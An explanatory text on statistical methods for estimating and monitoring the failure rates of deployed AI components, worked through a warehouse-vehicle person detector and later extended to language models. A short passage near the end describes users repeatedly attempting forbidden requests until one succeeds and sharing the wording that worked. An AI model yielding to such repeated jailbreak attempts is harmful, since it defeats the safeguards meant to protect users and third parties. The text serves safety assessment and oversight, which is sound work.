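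### What run-time checks can detect

A run-time check tests individual inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a safe response. It differs from in-service tracking, which looks for trends over many demands. The main difficulty, according to *Science of Safe AI*, is that the right answer isn't available at run time. A check therefore has to rely on signs that the detector may be wrong.

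One sign is an unfamiliar input. The check compares each new image with the training data, often using values from inside the network, and raises an alarm if the image is too different. It might flag an image of a person carrying a large board if the training data contained nobody like that. It would be less likely to flag someone crouching by a pallet if the scene looks like thousands of ordinary pallet images. Such a check could also warn when conditions move outside the range a certificate covers, but it would have its own error rate.

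Other checks estimate the detector's uncertainty. They raise an alarm when its confidence is close to the threshold for reporting a person, or when several separately trained networks disagree. These checks work poorly when the detector is confidently wrong, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

Consistency checks compare an output with earlier images, another sensor or the laws of motion. If the detector reports a person 15 metres away and then nobody a tenth of a second later, the person can't have vanished, so the vehicle should slow down. But comparison with earlier images can't help if the detector never found the person.

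Researchers often report how many unfamiliar inputs these checks overlook when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The other 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms. In the yard, that rate would affect 20,000 encounters a year and about 800,000 of the 16 million situations in which the path is empty. Each vehicle would stop needlessly about once an hour, so the operator would have to choose a less sensitive setting and measure again how many misses the check catches.

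A check can also detect most unfamiliar inputs and still overlook most misses. Suppose it flags 90% of the encounters with people carrying boards as unfamiliar, but none of those with people crouching by pallets. In the simplified table of five encounters, boards account for 40 of the 120 yearly misses, so detecting 90% of the unfamiliar cases catches 36 misses, or 30% of the total, and leaves 84.

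### Calculating the failures that remain

The share that matters is the share of the detector's failures that the check catches early enough for the safe response to work:

residual failures = original failures × (1 − share caught in time)

If a check catches 90% of the yard's misses in time, 120 · 0.1 = 12 misses remain in a fleet-year. If it catches only 80%, 24 remain, so a modest error in the measured share can double the residual failures. A miss does not count as caught if the alarm comes too late for the vehicle to stop.

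Suppose the same check raises false alarms in 0.1% of encounters. With 400,000 encounters a year, it causes about 400 emergency stops that are needless because the detector has already found the person and the vehicle is braking normally. The check also catches 108 misses a year, so only about one alarm in five is for a real miss.

These 400 stops don't include false alarms when the path is empty. If the check also raises an alarm in 0.1% of those situations, it causes another 16,000 stops a year. If the 0.1% were a rate per frame and each encounter lasted 30 frames, the check could cause up to 12,000 needless stops during encounters instead of 400.

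The 90% catch rate needs evidence from real misses, and the original test contains only three. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 90% of misses, testers need 29 independent misses, all caught in time. If the check fails to catch one, they need 46 in total. At the measured miss rate, collecting even 29 would take about 97,000 encounters. As with the scanner, staged encounters would provide the evidence sooner.

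### Checks that fail on the same inputs

If the scanner still stops the vehicle in 99% of the remaining encounters, the 12 misses lead to 0.12 collisions per fleet-year. Even at the upper bound of 310 misses, the check leaves 31, which lead to 0.31 collisions, below the limit of 0.8. On these figures, the yard would meet its requirement without a better detector.

But the scanner's 99% was for all the detector's misses, and the check changes which misses remain. In the following invented cases, the detector again misses 120 people a year and the scanner fails to stop the vehicle for 1.2 of them:

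| What the check catches | Misses left a fleet-year | Collisions a fleet-year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of misses, whether or not the scanner would stop the vehicle | 12 | 0.12 |
| 90% of misses, but none of those on which the scanner fails | 12 | 1.2 |
| 10% of misses, because it usually fails when the detector does | 108 | about 1.1 |

In the second case, the check removes 108 misses but prevents no collisions, because the scanner would have stopped the vehicle in all of those encounters anyway. This could happen if a pallet hides part of a crouching person from both the camera and the scanner. The scanner then fails in 10% of the encounters that reach it instead of 1%, although the scanner itself has not changed.

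The third case could arise if developers tested the check on artificial errors. A check that uses the detector's own internal values might catch 90% of the misses caused by added noise but overlook most real misses, because the missed people produce the same internal values as an empty path.

Testers should therefore record, for each staged miss, both whether the check raised an alarm in time and whether the scanner stopped the vehicle, because separate success rates for the check and the scanner can't distinguish the first two cases in the table. The operator should also choose a check for its performance on the 1.2 encounters a year that the scanner doesn't handle. A check that caught only those would catch 1% of the detector's misses, but it would prevent every expected collision from a missed person.

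## Tracking the failure rate in service

The yard's safety argument relies on an assumed failure rate, but the actual rate may rise after the vehicles enter service. In-service tracking uses the results of many encounters to test whether the actual rate is still no higher than the assumed one. Suppose the operator has accepted the measured 120 misses a year for a trial period, although the limit is 80. The vehicles have the detector and the scanner, but not the extra run-time check.

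### Counting misses instead of collisions

At the scanner's assumed 99% success rate, its log should contain about 119 missed people a year, or 2.3 a week. The simplest alarm is a threshold on the weekly count. If misses are independent, the count reaches seven or more in 0.9% of weeks at this rate, so a threshold of seven gives a false alarm about once every two years. If the miss rate doubles, the probability rises to 18% a week, and the alarm takes between five and six weeks on average. In that time the detector would miss about 13 more people than expected, which adds 0.13 collisions at one collision per 100 misses.

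Collisions are too rare to use for tracking the failure rate. The expected number at the yard is 1.2 a year, and an alarm set at four or more in a year would go off falsely in about 3% of years. But if the collision rate doubled, the alarm would have only a 22% chance of going off in a given year. The operator therefore counts precursors, which are events that can lead to harm and occur much more often than the harm itself. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, name the detection of precursors as one of the main aims of monitoring a learned component. They argue that one wrong output rarely causes harm in a well-designed system, but the longer a component keeps failing, the more likely it is that other faults will coincide with its failures.

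Counting precursors works only while the ratio of precursors to collisions stays the same. Suppose dirt on the scanners lowers their success rate from 99% to 90%. The log would then show 108 missed people a year instead of 119, while collisions would rise from 1.2 to 12. The lower count would look like a slight improvement, so the operator has to test the scanners separately.

Misses that come together cause false alarms. If they come in independent batches of ten, as in the earlier example, about one week in five contains a batch and sets off the alarm at seven, even though nothing is wrong. Counting each batch as one event removes most of these alarms, but someone has to decide which misses belong together.

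A fleet total can also hide one bad vehicle. If a scratched lens makes a single vehicle miss ten times as many people, the fleet's count rises by less than 5%. The operator could flag any vehicle with four or more logged misses in a year. This rule would have an 84% chance of catching the scratched lens within a year, and would produce about two false flags every three years among 200 healthy vehicles.

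An early alarm may mean that the original test underestimated the miss rate by chance. If the true rate had been at its upper bound of 310 misses a year from the start, the weekly alarm would go off within three weeks on average. A full year in service would remove most of this uncertainty. If 119 misses were logged in that year, the 95% upper bound would fall from 310 to about 140 a year, provided the scanner's 99% figure is right.

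### Changed inputs and more failures

The size of a change in the camera images doesn't reliably indicate its effect on the failure rate. If every worker gets a new orange jacket, nearly every image of a person changes, but the detector may find people as well as before. By contrast, the layout change in the simplified table of five encounters altered the type of fewer than three encounters in a thousand but multiplied the misses by ten. A check on the overall mix of inputs could easily overlook a change that small.

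*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) calls these changes benign and harmful, and argues that only the harmful ones should raise an alarm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, gave it altered images in batches of 50, and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10 percentage points. Of the alterations they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to small photographs, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

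They also tried an older method that tests whether new data still follow the same pattern as earlier data. It behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. It did not detect a harmful change that was present from the first observation, because the data never changed after that.

Kaakai and Raffi's own test measures how well their monitors detect changed inputs. The monitors check for images that are too bright, too dark or too blurred for a network that inspects welds in a car-parts factory. An independent laboratory tried them on 11,000 images. The monitors caught at least 90% of the clearly degraded images but also raised many false alarms. The laboratory counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the network was wrong about the weld, so the 90% is not the share of failures caught.

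Changes in exposure also affect the weekly count of misses. If people start crossing the lanes twice as often, the count doubles even though the detector misses the same share of them. The alarm is still justified, because the risk has doubled. Dividing the misses by the number of encounters shows whether the detector or the traffic has changed, so the operator should keep counting traffic.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

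An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator uses it once. If the operator tests each week's count at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Pooling all the data collected so far slows the problem down but doesn't remove it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of up to 1,000 results and calculated an ordinary 90% lower bound on the average. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, when they checked it once at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recalculated it as results arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

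One remedy is to divide the 5% among all future looks. If each look gets half the allowance of the one before, the allowance at week 52 is about 10⁻¹⁷, and no realistic count would trigger an alarm. If the i-th look instead gets a share proportional to 1/i², the allowance at week 52 is about one in 90,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that even this division gives looser bounds than a method designed for continuous use, because it ignores how much data successive looks share.

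### Charts and tests for continuous use

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that a weekly threshold would ignore. Each week the operator adds the number of logged misses, x, and subtracts a reference value between the normal and the doubled rate. If the total would be negative, the operator sets it to zero. With a reference value of 3,

S = max(0, previous S + x − 3)

and the alarm goes off when S reaches 6. At the assumed rate, this chart gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. It detects a doubling in 4.4 weeks on average if S was zero when the rate rose. The chart's advantage over the weekly threshold is larger for a smaller change. A 50% rise takes about 11 weeks to detect, compared with 17 for the threshold.

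A sequential test measures how much better a doubled rate explains the data than the assumed rate does. The original version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, requires knowing the distribution of the data under each rate, and the Poisson approximation provides both distributions for the yard. The unrounded weekly average at the assumed rate is 2.28, so a weekly count of x is 2ˣ · e^(−2.28) times as probable at the doubled rate as at the assumed one. The operator keeps a running product of these weekly ratios and raises an alarm if it reaches 20.

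This rule has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs. This follows from Ville's inequality, which implies that a gambler who starts with one coin in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. If the miss rate is no higher than assumed, the product behaves like the gambler's money.

A confidence sequence gives the same kind of guarantee for a bound. It is a series of bounds, one for each look, that are all correct together with a stated probability. The sequential test can be turned into one by finding every average rate that the test would reject. After t weeks with N logged misses in total, the 95% lower bound on the average weekly rate is

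L = (0.693 · N − 3.00) / t

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and 3.00 that of 20. The alarm goes off when L rises above 2.28, which happens exactly when the product of ratios passes 20.

In this invented run, the miss rate doubles after the third week:

| Week | Logged misses | CUSUM total, S | Product of ratios | Lower bound, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
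| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 (alarm) | 2.4 | 1.93 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.4 | 2.14 |
| 9 | 6 | 11 | 42 (alarm) | 2.36 (alarm) |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 6, and the other two do so in week 9. No week reaches seven misses, so the simple threshold never triggers an alarm.

The sequential test is slower here because its product still includes the three good weeks. In normal operation the product roughly halves every week, so after a good year it is around 10⁻¹⁶, and a doubling of the failure rate would then take about ten months to detect. The CUSUM never goes below zero, so earlier good weeks can't keep lowering it, but this also makes an eventual false alarm certain.

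Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a general way to get the same effect. The operator starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests signals a change. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With weekly steps and a δ of 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 weeks, so raising it to two years requires a δ of about 1%.

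However long monitoring continues, the bound L in the table approaches only 69% of the true average, so it can't detect a rise of less than 44%. More advanced confidence sequences combine the tests for many possible rises, and their bounds approach the true average itself.

### Risk tracking with a guarantee

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build the first method for tracking a deployed model's risk with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Risk here is the average of any bounded score for mistakes, such as the error rate. The method uses the original test data to calculate an upper bound on the risk, and it keeps updating a lower bound on the risk in service. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The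 guarantee requires independent observations but allows conditions to keep changing.

This comparison would be far too insensitive for the yard. The upper bound of 310 misses a year is 5.9 logged misses a week, so a doubling to 4.6 a week would never trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of the upper bound, and the yard should set that limit to the rate assumed in its safety argument.

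The running risk is an average since the start of service, which dilutes recent changes. If the miss rate is constant for a year and then doubles, the average takes another year to rise by 50%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses confidence sequences to detect the change itself, and finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

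The experiments used to test these methods involve frequent errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas used tolerances of 5 and 10 percentage points, which are more than 150 times the yard detector's miss rate. Their results support the false-alarm guarantee and the distinction between harmful and benign changes, but they don't show how quickly the method would detect a doubling of the miss rate from 0.03% to 0.06%.

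### Missing and late labels

Every method so far requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In the yard, someone has to watch the recording of each scanner stop and decide whether a person was there and, if so, whether the detector missed them.

These labels can arrive late without invalidating the guarantee, as Podkopaev and Ramdas note, but the delay adds to the time before an alarm. If the reviewers are four weeks behind, the CUSUM detects a doubling after 8.4 weeks instead of 4.4. Reviewers should record a miss in the week it happened and keep that week off the chart until they have finished reviewing it. Otherwise the newest weeks will look better than they were.

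Under-reporting is harder to notice than delay. If the miss rate doubles and staff start recording only half of the misses, the recorded weekly count stays at 2.3. Staff may under-report for ordinary reasons, such as the hour of paperwork each report requires.

Auditing a random sample of stops can reveal misses that staff did not record. Suppose the scanners stop the vehicles 5,000 times a year for any reason, and staff record 119 of these stops as missed people. An auditor picks 500 of the other 4,881 at random and finds that five, or 1%, were also missed people. The estimated number of unrecorded misses is then 49 a year, with a 95% upper bound of about 100. The sample has to be random, because stops that somebody already found suspicious would give too high an estimate.

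The audit covers only encounters in which the scanner worked. The 1.2 encounters a year that both devices miss are among 400,000 others, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 3% chance of including one.

Several methods are designed to get more from the few labels available. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) mentions work on delayed labels, learned estimates of the error, labels requested from experts, and random audits of a period of operation. A learned estimate of the error is a proxy label that a machine can produce for every encounter. The detector's confidence could serve as one, but it would not reveal anyone the detector confidently missed.

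### Combining true and synthetic labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to work with a small number of true labels and many synthetic labels from a second model. The extended method uses the true labels to correct for the second model's average error.

False alarms in the yard are common enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a second model examines 15,000 recordings of an empty path and flags 2.4% of them as false alarms by the detector. People check another 1,000 recordings and find 20 false alarms, but the second model flagged 25. Its rate is therefore 0.5 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 1.9%. This correction is right on average even if the second model is poor, provided both sets of recordings are random samples from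 the same period.

In the main experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 inputs without labels. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that used only the true labels and one that used none:

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Combined labels | True labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | step 600 | alarm at about 760 | alarm at about 800 |
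| Photographs with increasing noise, scored by squared error, with the monitored model labelling its own inputs | not stated | alarm at about 760 | alarm at about 790 |
| Questions to a language model | step 280 | alarm at about 500 | alarm at about 530 |

In the first task, the method without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Such methods also need hard-to-check assumptions about the model's errors to guarantee a false-alarm rate.

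The combined method cut the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the last. This gain is useful but modest, given that the first alarm used about 11,400 synthetic labels to save about 40 true ones. Better labelling models helped more. On the language-model task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model reported and at step 450 with the strongest. The experiments generally allowed a 25% total chance of a false alarm, far more than most safety teams would accept. A stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

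Synthetic labels can also slow detection. A single score lies between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate can lie between −1 and 2 when the synthetic labels have full weight, so the bound has to allow for a wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the second model's judgements follow the true errors closely enough to outweigh the effect of this wider range. Their software adjusts the weight using past data.

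A weekly random sample of 1,000 encounters at the yard contains 0.3 misses on average, and about three samples in four contain none. The true labels for such a sample are therefore too few to check whether the second model is finding the people the detector missed. The scanner's log is more informative because it selects the encounters in which something went wrong.

### Estimating the source of a rise

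An alarm shows that the failure rate has probably risen, but not why. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that also estimates how much of the risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model. The monitor observes only what the system receives and does. At each step it predicts the next interaction and measures how improbable the prediction made the actual one. It then updates its estimates of three slowly changing hidden quantities, one for each source, and can restrict the source that seems responsible.

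Banerjee and Raju prove limits on the delay and on false alarms, but under strong assumptions. The hidden quantities must follow a simple linear model with bell-shaped noise. The theorem on delay also assumes that the monitor has information about the new conditions and uses it correctly from the moment they begin, but in practice the main difficulty is discovering that conditions have changed.

If a fault shifts the observations by one standard deviation of their noise, about 40 independent observations are enough to identify which of two possible sources caused it with 95% confidence. This requires the two sources to affect the observations differently. In the yard, a scratched lens is a hardware fault and unfamiliar clothing is a gap in the training data, but both might only make the detector less confident, in which case more observations would not distinguish them.

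CENTRY is still a theoretical proposal. Banerjee and Raju list the tests it needs, including deliberately changing one component at a time to see whether the right estimate changes. Their numerical example, an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines, uses assumed values rather than values fitted to data. The yard could find a scratched lens more simply by comparing each vehicle's misses with those of the other 199.

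### Failures too rare to track

No monitor can quickly show that a very rare failure is still very rare. The CUSUM detects a doubling of the miss rate after about 20 logged misses on average, however long those take to accumulate. Collisions are about a hundredth as frequent, so the same chart would take more than eight years to detect a doubling in their rate. Better statistics can reduce the number of events needed, but not to zero.

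The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the failure rate is acceptable, for the same reason. Suppose a system's failure rate should be 10⁻⁹ an hour but is actually a hundred times higher. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still have a 55% chance of flying for two years without a failure.

Even in the yard, it takes longer to show that the collision rate is within the limit than to detect that it is too high. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit of 0.8 collisions per fleet-year, the yard would need three years and nine months without a collision. If the true rate were half the limit, the yard would have only a 22% chance of going that long without one.

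Precursors shorten the wait only for failures that produce them. When both the detector and the scanner miss a person, the log has no entry, so a collision may be the first record of that kind of failure.

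## Acting on what in-service tracking shows

An alarm reduces risk only if someone acts on it, so the operator should decide how to respond before the vehicles enter service. After an alarm, the losses from stopping the fleet are certain and immediate, while the collisions it would prevent are only probable, and someone can always argue that a few extra misses were due to chance. If staff raise the threshold after seeing the count, the calculated false-alarm rate and delay no longer apply.

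The right response depends on the cause, so most alarms should start an investigation. If misses have risen because staff moved pallets into the lanes, the operator can narrow the operating conditions by keeping vehicles out of those lanes until the pallets are gone. Returning to an earlier version of the detector would probably not help, because that version would miss crouching people too. A return to the earlier version makes more sense when the rise follows a software update. A lower speed limit or another safeguard can help before anyone knows the cause. Stopping the vehicles is the last resort. This works in a yard because a parked vehicle is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers have to provide a fallback in advance.

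### Setting warning and stop levels

A failure budget is the number of failures that the safety argument allows in a given period. For the yard's trial, it is 120 misses a year, or 1.2 expected collisions. Suppose the operator decides that a rise in the miss rate may use up at most an eighth of that budget, or 15 extra misses, before the vehicles slow down or stop. If the rate doubles, the detector misses 2.3 extra people a week, so the operator has 6.5 weeks to respond. If the rate rises fivefold, the detector misses 9.2 extra people a week, and the operator has 1.6 weeks.

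These limits can be compared with the average delay for each possible threshold on the weekly count:

| Logged misses in a week | False alarms at the assumed rate | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if it rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | one in 12 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 1.0 week |
| 6 or more | one in 8 months | 3.3 weeks | 1.0 week |
| 7 or more | one in 2 years | 5.7 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
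| 8 or more | one in 8 years | 11 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 10 or more | one in 140 years | 54 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

The operator sets the warning level at seven, the highest threshold that detects a doubling of the rate within 6.5 weeks on average. A warning starts an investigation and lowers the speed limit until the investigation ends. The operator sets the stop level at ten, which meets the limit for a fivefold rise. A warning level of five would prevent about eight misses each time the rate doubled, but it would cause four false warnings a year, and staff might stop taking warnings seriously.

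The average detection delay leaves the operator less than a week to lower the speed limit after a doubling, and less than two days to stop the fleet after a fivefold rise. A four-week backlog in reviewing the scanner's log would use up all of that time in either case. The budget holds only on average, because about one doubling in ten would go undetected for 12 weeks.

The operator also needs a rule for collisions. Even if every assumption is correct, the yard has a 70% chance of at least one collision in the trial year. A rule that ended the trial after one collision would therefore probably end it even if nothing had changed. After a collision, the operator should instead stop the vehicle involved and start an investigation.

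The trial also needs an end date. If the scanner logs the expected 119 missed people in the year, the 95% lower bound on the detector's misses will be about 103 a year, which is above the permanent limit of 80. The operator should therefore decide at the start what must improve before the vehicles may continue.

### Starting small and expanding

If all 200 vehicles start on the same day, a wrong assumption affects the whole yard at once. The operator could instead start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast such an expansion can safely go. It uses the probability that a system will get through a limited further period without a mishap, rather than trying to demonstrate a very low failure rate. The confidence horizon is the longest period for which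 that probability is high enough.

The calculation starts with the assessor's confidence, P, that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. Let u be the probability that a faulty system would have completed the past operation without a mishap. If the planned operation is k times as long as the past operation, and demands are independent, then

P(no mishap ahead) = [P + (1 − P) · uᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) · u]

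Since u is unknown, the method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, uses the least favourable value. This value is intermediate, because a system with a serious fault would probably have failed already, and one with a very slight fault will probably survive the next period too. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, the least favourable u is about 0.69, and the probability of no mishap is at least 94%. Two months of safe operation with a fixed fleet would therefore support about ten more months.

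A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of elapsed time. Five times as much further operation then takes only 1.45 times as long as the past operation did, so one year of past operation supports about a year and a half of further operation.

In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles operate for two years, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for those five. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the same 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

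The yard's detector has known misses, so it can't supply the starting confidence. Bishop and colleagues intend this version mainly for vehicles in restricted places, where a simple, well-verified safety monitor might have no dangerous faults. For early tests of road vehicles, they replace "no faults" with a very low accident rate. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in the tests. The planned driving can then be up to three times the past driving. If one car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, those 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, or another 4.3 months with nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, the approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

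A single mishap destroys the confidence built up in this way, because it contradicts the belief that the system has no faults. Losing that confidence is reasonable early on, since an acceptably safe car should almost never have a serious accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. Later, even an acceptably safe car will have accidents, so assessors need the methods that allow for failures.

### The risk to early users

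Staged deployment limits how many people face the uncertainty, but the first users still face all of it. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with a system whose developers claim a mishap probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the true probability is 10⁻², the first users' risk is

0.9 · 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 · 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This risk is 10,000 times the claimed one. It falls as safe operation makes the bad case less likely, so later users benefit from a risk that earlier users took. Such doubt is realistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the earlier assessment was badly wrong.

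Incremental deployment is usually defended because it contains the risk for the whole fleet (Strigini, 2023), but that doesn't justify the risk to a pallet handler who works beside the first ten vehicles and never agreed to take part. A better defence is to reduce the harm if the main claim is wrong. Strigini suggests backup claims, such as evidence that the mishap probability is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the claim of 10⁻⁷ fails. If that backup claim is certain, the first users' risk falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. The yard could get a similar benefit by starting at low speed in fenced lanes, but success there would be weak evidence of safety in open lanes at full speed.

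### What happens to the evidence after a change

Adding old results to new ones can hide a rise in the failure rate. Suppose the detector misses 120 people in 400,000 encounters over a year. The yard then moves pallets into the lanes, which raises the miss rate tenfold. In the next week, the detector misses 23 people in about 7,700 encounters. The combined rate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the old 3 × 10⁻⁴, although the current rate is 3 × 10⁻³. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the rates before and after a major change as two separate unknowns, and the assessor has to justify any belief that links them.

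Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study how much old evidence is worth when the setting changes but the system does not. In their August 2026 example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The car has had no failures in either period. The assessor is 80% confident that its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per driving scenario in each period, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. The second belief is based on difficult scenarios making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

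Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider the claim that a car's summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³. After 200 summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 84.4% without any winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios, roughly the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios would give. Confidence then levels off, however much winter data the assessor adds. Winter data can make it unlikely that the car is unsafe in both seasons, but it can't remove the 10% doubt that summer might be worse.

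The exact figures are uncertain because the paper omits its proof and the stated beliefs allow less favourable results. With no winter data, the formula for failure-free tests given earlier guarantees only 83% confidence. One prior that meets all the stated conditions gives 85% after 1,000 winter scenarios but only 76% after 10,000. Under that prior, the car is safest in winter in exactly the cases where summer is worse, so a long winter without failures makes those cases more likely. Extra winter data can therefore lower the guaranteed confidence instead of leaving it level.

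Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. If the yard retrains its detector, the old miss count no longer applies, but testers can run the new detector on the old recordings and count its misses directly, provided the yard hasn't changed. In recordings where the vehicle braked, they must allow for the possibility that the new detector would have triggered braking at a different moment, which would have changed the later images. If the yard has changed but the detector has not, they can reweight the old results for each kind of encounter by how often it now occurs.

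Both methods depend on detailed records. Salako and Muhammad suggest logging each decision with the software version, the sensor data and the operating conditions. They acknowledge that this isn't always feasible, but cite an American trial of connected vehicles that recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later added details such as lighting and weather.

### Legal duties and standards

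Several laws and standards require monitoring after a product enters service, but none of the following sets a failure rate at which every operator must act:

| Rule | Main duty | Numerical trigger for failures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's life | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | None; one serious incident is enough |
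| UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | Monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority | None |
| ANSI/UL 4600, on autonomous products | Compare safety performance indicators with thresholds | Yes, set by the developer |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents | Yes, defined by the manufacturer |

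A safety performance indicator under UL 4600 tests a particular claim in the safety case. The yard's threshold of seven logged misses a week could be one, because reaching it casts doubt on the claim of 120 misses a year. The medical-device rule similarly requires the maker of a polyp detector to state in its surveillance plan how it will identify a significant increase and over what period. Both rules require the maker to choose a number in advance, but a lenient choice can delay any response.

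The dates for Article 72 of the AI Act are not entirely clear, although it is often described as postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, amends the Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for classifying and building high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX.

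Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to one group of regulated products that includes medical devices. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so it is unclear how much the monitoring duty can require until they do. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

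If the yard were in the EU, its vehicles would probably count as machinery, and under the amendment Article 72 does not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements that reflect Articles 72 and 73 to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the regulation's existing health and safety requirements still apply in full, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, although there are no harmonised standards for AI under the regulation yet.

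## Applying the method to language models and agents

A language model writes replies to users' messages, and an agent is a language model that also uses tools, such as a web browser, over many steps to complete a task. For both, the expected number of failures is still the failure probability per demand times the number of demands, but the number of demands is much larger. The yard has 400,000 encounters a year, while people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). A failure that occurs once in 100 million queries would happen ten times in every billion.

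Other parts of the method are harder to apply to language models and agents. Developers have not agreed whether to count a single message, a whole conversation or a task that takes an agent hours as one demand. They have no agreed list of failures either. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring AI systems by failure rate and mean time between failures, but adds that the definition of a failure depends on the field of use. A general-purpose model also has no clear operational design domain, because people can ask it about anything.

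A failure rate measured on ordinary use predicts accidental failures better than deliberate ones. The people in the yard don't try to hide from the detector, but some users try to make a model fail. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. If that person publishes the wording that worked, others will copy it, and the failure rate will rise even though the model has not changed.

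### Forecasting from past conversations

The closest equivalent to a random sample of the yard's encounters is a random sample of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such samples. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour for the new model.

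They compared forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series with the rates measured after release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the measured rates. Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

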